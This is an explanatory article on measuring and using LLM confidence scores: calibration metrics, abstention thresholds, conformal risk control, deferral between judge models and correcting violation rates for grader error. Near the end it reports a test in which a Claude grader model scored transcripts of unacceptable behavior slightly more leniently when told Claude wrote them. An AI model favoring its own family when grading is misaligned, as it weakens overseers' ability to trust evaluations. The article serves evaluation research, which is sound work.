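Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

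ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average, and the difference can be in either direction.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier = (1 / n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model gets its best expected Brier score by stating 70% confidence, so the measure rewards confidence scores that match the actual chance of being right.

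AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

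A risk-coverage curve shows what happens when a tester keeps only the answers that score at least some threshold t:

coverage(t) = answers kept / n

risk(t) = wrong answers kept / answers kept

If the scores are useful, risk falls as the threshold rises and coverage shrinks. Some researchers summarize this relationship with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk across coverage levels.

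### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives 0.9 to each right answer and 0.5 to each wrong one.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.082 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
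| Risk when keeping 70 answers | 30% on average, chosen at random | 0% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the 30 wrong answers. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 would separate Model B's right answers from its wrong ones, even though that model is badly calibrated. A developer should therefore measure both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

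Model B is also easier to fix. Replacing its scores of 0.9 with 1 and its scores of 0.5 with 0 would reduce its calibration error to zero without changing the model. Replacing Model A's scores in this way could not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score.

The log has to contain the score and the grade for each answer. Averages alone would show confidence of 0.70 for Model A and 0.78 for Model B, with 70% accuracy for both, but would not show that Model B scored every correct answer higher than every wrong one.

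The Brier score combines calibration and sorting, but it also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that got 95 of 100 answers right and gave every answer a confidence of 0.95 would have a Brier score of 0.0475. That is better than Model B's, even though identical confidence scores would be useless for sorting right answers from wrong ones.

### How bins and sample size affect calibration error

With ten bins, Model B's calibration error is 0.22. With one bin, it equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is only 0.08 because underconfidence in right answers partly cancels overconfidence in wrong ones. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the error is 0.22 if a score of exactly 0.5 belongs to the lower bin and 0.08 if it belongs to the upper. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warned that using too few bins can underestimate the error in this way.

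Using too many bins has the opposite effect and makes the measured error too high. Each bin then holds few answers, so its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, and the formula counts every difference as error. If a perfectly calibrated model gave ten answers at 5% confidence, ten at 15% and so on up to 95%, its true calibration error would be zero, but the measured error would average about 0.10. With 1,000 answers at each level, it would average about 0.01.

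In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers. The remaining bias in the estimated calibration error shrinks at the same rate, so halving it would take about eight times as many answers. Developers can also report the Brier score, which doesn't require choosing bins.

In practice, the method of estimating calibration error may matter less than other choices. When Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities, changing the method moved the gap between the two by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287. Each of their tests had at least 734 questions, so the method would probably matter more in a smaller test.

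### What recent tests found

Developers seldom publish such measurements. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The earlier GPT-4 report had included them. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who usually have to rely on the confidence percentages that models state. Their studies do not yet cover the newest models.

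ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

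| Tested | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The human did better than it appears from the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it could have scored 0.143 by giving a confidence of 82.7% every time. The human got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by the same method. The human's actual confidence scores improved on that result by about 0.10, compared with 0.04 for Gemini's. But this was one person, with internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

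Whether a model looks overconfident depends partly on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex, who had already reached a given age, would die. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years, and US life tables give the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. A developer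 could therefore make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by choosing harder or easier questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. All five, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were overconfident.

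Ghosh and Panday (2026) tested four models in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, and Kimi K2 had the worst result. Its calibration error was 0.726 and its accuracy was 23.3%, so its average stated confidence was about 96% if it was overconfident throughout. Grading errors could contribute to a calibration error this large, since marking right answers wrong makes an overconfident model look worse.

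### Stated percentages compared with probabilities

Studies disagree about whether stated percentages or token probabilities give better confidence scores. Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and two Llama models and found similar calibration, with stated percentages often slightly ahead. But the models had reasoned before answering, which distorts the token probabilities.

Kim and Kang avoided that problem by using short answers without reasoning, and they held the answers fixed. Across five models and four sets of questions, stated percentages had an average calibration error of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities had a calibration error of about 0.31 whether the researchers read them after the bare question or after the original prompt. The probabilities were mostly too low in the first case and too high in the second. Their AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question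 and 0.757 after the original prompt, so they separated correct from incorrect answers better than stated percentages did only when read after the original prompt.

The researchers also supplied answers for the models to rate. The models gave the correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. Asking a model to check another system's answer may therefore reveal little about whether that answer is correct, at least with models of this size.

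### Reasoning models

On the life-expectancy questions, five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. The two groups guessed almost equally well, so better knowledge does not explain the gap. But the chat group included older and smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3, which may explain some of it.

Testing one model at several reasoning settings gives a cleaner comparison, and the results are mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 improved from low to standard effort but not from standard to high. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident experts were in statements about climate. It overestimated their confidence by 6 points without reasoning and by 21.3 points with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens. By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found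 that longer reasoning was associated with lower, better-calibrated confidence on problems with several solutions.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that calibration error rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude as reasoning increased. That analysis covered only questions the models got wrong at every setting. When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals average confidence, so more reasoning raised the models' average confidence in their wrong answers. These figures don't measure whether it also raised their confidence in correct answers.

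### Training from human feedback

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further, often by rewarding responses that people prefer, and this can damage calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions, so training on text tends to correct the mismatch. Training on rewards does not, because if an answer is right 60% of the time and no other does better, the model gets the most reward by always giving that answer. Repeated samples then agree 100% of the time.

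The researchers tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many of the models with further training were overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the version trained on preferences was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version trained only on example answers.

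The theory also predicts that reasoning can worsen calibration, because a model cannot estimate the distribution of its answers before working through the problem. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts gave a different answer.

Training models with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, also seems to make their confidence scores less accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that this training made models more overconfident, although their calibration errors on mathematics were already above 0.3 beforehand.

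The chat format adds to models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as the user's. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a score reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

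Such training does not always cause overconfidence, however. Claude Opus 4.6, a fully trained commercial model, was underconfident on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench*. Extra training can also make confidence scores more accurate. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, the CalibSFT method reduced calibration error, measured with repeated answers, from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in its training data, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on others.

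### Long answers

A single confidence score for a long answer cannot show which of its claims to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for such answers. One approach is to score each name, date or other specific item separately.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used probes to detect invented entities in the output of two main models. The simpler probes had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87, and more elaborate ones reached 0.89 and 0.90. An entropy baseline reached only 0.74 and 0.71, although it did much better on short trivia answers. The probes performed about as well on a separate, held-out set of long answers, which is more encouraging than the near-chance results from other studies. However, with the threshold set so that the best probes wrongly flagged 10% of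 genuine entities, they still missed about three in ten invented ones.

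## How confidence scores are used and misused

A developer can use a confidence score to decide what to do with a single answer or label. If the score is low, the model can abstain, a person can check the case, or a stronger grader can judge it again. A developer with time to read only 200 of 50,000 test records can start with those with the lowest grader confidence scores.

Reading records in order of confidence works as long as wrong labels tend to get lower scores than right ones. The other uses need a threshold, and the best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose checking a label costs $2 and an uncorrected mistake costs $50. Checking saves money on average when the chance of a mistake is above 4%, so if the scores are calibrated and the reviewer is always right, the developer should check every label with confidence below 96%.

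### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose that a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain when it is lower. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, t is 0.5. A penalty of 3 points raises t to 0.75, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.9. With no penalty, t is zero, so the model should guess even when its confidence is very low.

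A company can also use the rule in reverse, to choose a threshold. If a wrong answer does λ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). A company that thinks a false statement about a drug does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good should set the threshold at 0.95.

### Why tests of accuracy reward guessing

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. OpenAI gives the example of a test that asks for a stranger's birthday, where a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and an abstention has none. In a 2025 paper with a Georgia Tech researcher, OpenAI argued that this helps explain why hallucinations persist. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure will get the higher accuracy. Developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favor models that guess.

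"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, might score an abstention lower than an answer rated fair despite its errors. The paper concluded that adding a few hallucination tests would make little difference as long as the main tests still rewarded guessing.

They proposed stating the threshold and the penalty in each question. A hidden penalty is unfair to some models, because a bold model does best under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

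*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%, so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to reject the method. When the questions stated a one-point penalty for errors, the same method raised all four models' scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

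The incentive also reversed when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models. The method still raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty did improve the models' ordinary answers, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. A stated rule can also correct a comparison distorted by caution. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini when it was free to abstain, but more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%) when the researchers told both models to guess.

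Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposal. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, and sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for a hedged answer. The researchers also note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Rates fell while accuracy dominated the leaderboards, so the incentive to guess can explain only part of why models hallucinate.

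### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer would lose them points, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models almost never abstained, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. The researchers then discarded every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On a very hard test with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, and GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But every score was still below zero, because the models were so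 overconfident that many wrong answers were kept.

A model may also abstain often whatever the threshold is. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, for example abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. A tester who tried only one threshold could have mistaken the 91% abstention rate for compliance with the threshold.

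Prompt wording matters for larger models too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Of the 20 paraphrases the researchers tried, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%.

Training can make a model respond to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. The training method samples several answers to a question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The division removes the effect of the penalty's size. If six answers are right and two are wrong, the right ones get +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether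 the penalty is 1 point or 9.

He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which would otherwise have dominated the training. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model was more careful at higher targets, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would still have got 81%, so a developer that needs a particular error rate has to measure it.

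### Setting a threshold on held-out data

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer needs held-out data, meaning graded answers not used for training or tuning. For example, a developer with 1,000 such answers might want to be 95% sure that at most 5% of the answers the system gives are wrong.

| Confidence threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong | Measured error rate | Upper bound |
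|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 27 | 4.5% | 6.2% |

The upper bound accounts for chance variation in the sample. At a threshold of 0.80, the measured error rate is below 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6.2%. The developer should therefore choose 0.90, the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the upper bound below 5%. Even with no errors, the developer would need at least 59 accepted answers to get the bound below 5%.

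*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) calculates its bounds in the same way but searches through 100 candidate thresholds. Each bound has some chance of being too low, so a search for the most permissive threshold that passes may find one that passed by luck. A method called Learn then Test corrects for this, according to *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026). A simpler solution is to fix a few thresholds in advance, test them from strictest to most permissive, and stop at the first failure.

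Such guarantees do not require calibrated scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the scores only to rank answers. If the ranking is poor, the system has to abstain more often, but the limit still holds.

If a model makes too many errors, the system has to withhold some answers even when confidence scores rank every wrong answer below every right one. If 24 of 100 answers are wrong and at most 10% of the answers given may be wrong, the system has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. With 42 wrong answers, the minimum is 35.6%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives this minimum as (error rate − limit)/(1 − limit), for cases where an answer is either fully right or fully wrong. A developer can use the formula to check whether a limit is practical before setting a threshold.

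Many of these methods are called conformal, but they guarantee different things. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that probably includes a good one, so a set of five could contain four wrong answers. Conformal risk control limits the average loss, for losses that never rise as the threshold gets stricter. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer meets this condition, but the error rate among accepted answers does not, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out. If a system accepts 20 answers and one is wrong, the error rate is 5%. A stricter threshold that removes ten right answers raises it to 10%.

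Salem and colleagues use "conformal risk control" to mean a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, so readers need to check whether a guarantee covers accepted answers or all questions. At the 0.90 threshold in the table, 3.0% of accepted answers are wrong, but 1.2% of all questions get a wrong answer.

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means roughly that future cases come from the same mix as the held-out ones. The assumption fails if users start asking harder questions, if the developer updates the model or the system prompt, or if an attacker chooses the prompts. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data but claims no such guarantee, including when the data shift. The grades must also be correct, because a threshold chosen with a lenient grader will let through errors the grader missed.

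### Passing uncertain cases to another judge

A grader can pass an uncertain case to another grader instead of abstaining. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested this in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) with five decision models, which choose between fixed labels and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The models checked 9,852 items for five types of error. The researchers compared the models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model that costs 10 to 200 times as much per item.

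For each type of error, Liu and colleagues ranked the three most accurate decision models. The best one judged every item and passed on those it was least confident about. The second judged these and could pass some to the third, which had to decide. The researchers tried passing on between 0% and 50% at each step, for a total of 36 combinations. The table shows the best balanced accuracy for each type of error. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items the models caught and the share of good items they cleared.

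| Type of error | Best decision model alone | With deferral | GPT-6 Sol | Share the first model passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 30% |
| Fabricated or unverifiable claim | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.0% | 20% |
| Not supported by the source text | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 20% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Breaks the user's instructions | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.9% | 10% |

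On the first three types, deferring to models that were less accurate overall still improved the results, and the three models together cost at most 3.3% as much as GPT-6 Sol. A weaker judge can help if it does better on the cases that are hard for the stronger one. Deferring too many cases lowered accuracy again, because the weaker judges then overruled good decisions. A majority vote of the three models, which gives them equal weight on every case, did worse than deferral on all five types.

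Deferral did not help with self-contradictions, where the models tended to make the same mistakes. For these and broken instructions, a developer would do better to pay for the stronger judge. The results come from replaying recorded judgments, so gains in live use may differ.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

A threshold that works on average may fail on a particular topic. Suppose 2% of accepted answers are wrong on easy topics and 20% on hard ones. If nine in ten accepted answers are on easy topics, the overall error rate is 3.8%, within a 5% limit. If that share falls to half, the overall error rate rises to 11%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Differences between topics can be large, as Yadav and Gurugubelli found when they compared contract clauses on dates and obligations.

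When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of question groups in their tests, errors under a single confidence threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each group eliminated the violations for two of three models on one benchmark, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

Moon found a similar problem when he applied a confidence threshold from one set of trivia questions to another. He used answers from the first set to convert the models' scores into probabilities, then accepted answers in the second set with an estimated chance of being right above 75%. Fewer than 75% of the accepted answers were right, and abstaining on every question would have scored better. When he swapped the sets, the system was too cautious.

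A confidence threshold set for one version of a model can be too permissive for the next. Moon compared the same models before and after training on human or AI preferences. Their average confidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about nine points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed. A threshold of 0.9 set before this training would probably accept more wrong answers afterward. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so setting a new threshold on fresh data should mostly solve the problem.

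Testing a threshold on the data used to choose it makes the result look too good. If a developer tries 36 settings and reports the best, some of that setting's advantage is luck. Liu and colleagues measured this by choosing the deferral rates on four-fifths of the items and testing them on the rest. Balanced accuracy fell by at most 0.52 points, but the advantage over GPT-6 Sol on fabricated claims and unsupported statements was no longer statistically significant. Some bias may remain, because the researchers still used all the items to choose and order the models.

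### Scores mistaken for something else

A model's average confidence matches its accuracy only if its overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, so a developer that has no graded answers may misstate accuracy by reporting average confidence in its place. On the hard test that Wang and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 89% and a calibration error of 0.499. If it was overconfident throughout, its accuracy was the difference, about 39%. GPT-4.1-mini had an average confidence of 91% and, by the same calculation, an accuracy of about 7%.

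Words such as "probably" or "I believe" do not correspond to any fixed probability, and a model can learn them as a matter of style. Readers may still take them for calibrated doubt and trust answers that have no hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi (2026) had two raters score 5,620 responses from five open-weight models. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Using hedges to separate right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. A developer that counted unhedged answers as confident and hedged ones as doubtful would learn little about the model's accuracy.

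Confidence that an answer is true is not evidence that the policy allows it. A model may assign 99% confidence to the steps for making a nerve agent, and the answer is more dangerous if it is correct. A log therefore needs separate scores for truth and for compliance, and the developer has to test each against its own labels. Confidence scores that work for one kind of judgment may not work as well for another. Liu and colleagues found that the decision models' confidence separated right from wrong judgments about fabricated claims with an average AUROC of 0.75, but only 0.64 for judgments about whether a response followed the user's instructions. They did not test safety policies.

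A grader's confidence can be treated as the probability that its label is right only if someone has checked it against correct labels. A grader that misinterprets a rule may still report complete confidence in its labels. GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its judgments a confidence of at least 0.9, and those judgments included 69% of its errors. If a developer sent only the remaining 12% of cases to human reviewers, the reviewers could find at most 31% of the errors. That is still two to three times as many as they would find in a random sample of the same size, so it is sensible to choose cases for review by low confidence. To find the other errors, the developer also has to check a random sample of the high-confidence labels.

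## How grading mistakes and small samples distort a rate

A grader that passes 99% of acceptable responses can still make a violation rate look ten times too high. When violations are rare, the acceptable responses it wrongly flags can outnumber the real violations.

### Why a good grader can get a rare rate wrong

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. Suppose a developer grades 100,000 responses, of which 100 (0.1%) are violations. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

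| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable responses | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All responses | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The measured rate is 1.09%, and about 92% of the flags are false. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall only to 1.04%, so the improvement could easily go unnoticed.

The same grader would do well on a stress test, marking 18.8% of responses as violations if the true rate were 20%. So a developer can't assume that a grader that works on hard prompts will also work on ordinary conversations. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimates that its automatic labeling would mark about 0.056% of the model's messages in ordinary ChatGPT use as potential harassment violations. A grader with a specificity of 99.95% would mark 0.05% even if the model never broke the policy.

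Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a grader's quality when violations are rare. The grader in the example labels 99.0% of responses correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

### How often real graders are wrong

Real graders can be much worse than the one in the example. Liu and colleagues found three models with almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%, at detecting statements unsupported by a source text. Two of them, pplx and jev, are cheap decision models. The table's last two columns apply their published error rates to an imaginary set of responses.

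| Grader | Bad responses missed | Good responses flagged | Measured rate if the true rate is 10% | Measured rate if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 29.5% |

Three developers could report hallucination rates of 10%, 21% and 35% for the same responses. The pplx figure is close to the true 10% only because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel out at that rate. With GPT-6 Sol as the grader, a 90% fall in the true hallucination rate would look like a fall of about a sixth.

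A grader's error rates also depend on the material it grades. The jev model missed 49% of the self-contradictions in one set of documents and 81% of those in a set of step-by-step reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people who independently judged claims extracted by the company's factuality grader agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which is some reassurance that it wasn't simply raising false alarms. But a single agreement figure doesn't separate false alarms from misses, and inspecting disagreements can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people overlooked. The measured share of wrong claims ranged from 4.5% to 12.9% across the four models, so disagreement over a quarter of the checked claims leaves a lot of doubt about those levels.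 The ranking of the models is more trustworthy, because the same grader judged all of them.

That argument fails if the grader favors some models. Anthropic tests for this by giving a Claude model transcripts of unacceptable behavior and telling it either that Claude produced them or that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts about 0.1 points higher out of 10 when told that Claude was the author, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias like this. A difference this small would matter only for cases close to the pass mark. The bias would also largely cancel out when comparing two Claude models, but not when comparing Claude with a competitor. The test measures the effect of being told who wrote a transcript, so it could miss favoritism toward a familiar writing style.

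Grading errors can also differ between two models from the same company. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from ChatGPT conversations had caused facts to be wrongly flagged as invented, possibly more often for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

Grading mistakes distort calibration too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that removing tasks with known grading errors improved agents' measured ability to predict their own success in almost every case. For example, if a model states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but the answer key marks a tenth of its right answers wrong, its measured accuracy is 85.5%. The model then looks overconfident by 9.5 points even though it is perfectly calibrated.

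### Correcting the measured rate

If a developer knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true rate. The measured rate has two parts, the violations that the grader catches and its false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate and gets a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

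true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, the correct rate. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, the method assumes that the grader does better than random guessing. If the grader flagged good and bad responses equally often, the denominator would be zero.

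*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is unstable when the grader is weak, because its denominator is small. The denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If both are 60%, it is 0.2, so the correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by five.

When violations are rare, even a good grader's corrected rate is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated specificity, because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, the measured rate and the false-alarm rate. If the developer in the example believed that specificity was 99.1% instead of 99.0%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it believed 98.9%, the corrected rate would be negative. To measure specificity to within 0.1 points, people would have to check about 38,000 acceptable responses. Errors in sensitivity matter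 much less. A mistaken value of 80% would raise the corrected rate only to 0.11%.

The correction works better when the thing being counted is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then corrected the rates for 65,704 pairs. Its confidence intervals came from 10,000 simulations, each using a new sample of papers and newly drawn values for sensitivity and specificity. The intervals therefore include uncertainty about the grader's accuracy, which ordinary intervals leave out. But because the grader wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, any measured rate below 3.2% would be corrected to a negative number.

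The labeled pairs in that study all involved AI reviews, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on pairs of human reviews. A developer makes a similar assumption when it measures a grader's error rates on an old model's responses and uses them to correct a new model's rate. If the new model writes longer answers or its violations are harder to spot, the correction may be wrong.

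### Which responses people should check

Checking the new model's own responses avoids that assumption. A method called prediction-powered inference starts with the violation rate that people find in a random sample, then uses the grader's labels to make the estimate more precise:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in sample)

Suppose people check 500 of 10,000 responses and find violations in 6%. The grader flagged 8% of those 500 and 9% of the full set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few violations. Setting λ to 1 adds the full one-point difference to the 6%, for an estimate of 7%. Setting it to zero leaves the grader out, and the developer chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. This method never divides by a small number, so it avoids the instability that a weak grader causes in the other formula.

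The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample. This works well for common failures. But if only one response in 1,000 is a violation, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one, far too few to measure the share of violations the grader catches.

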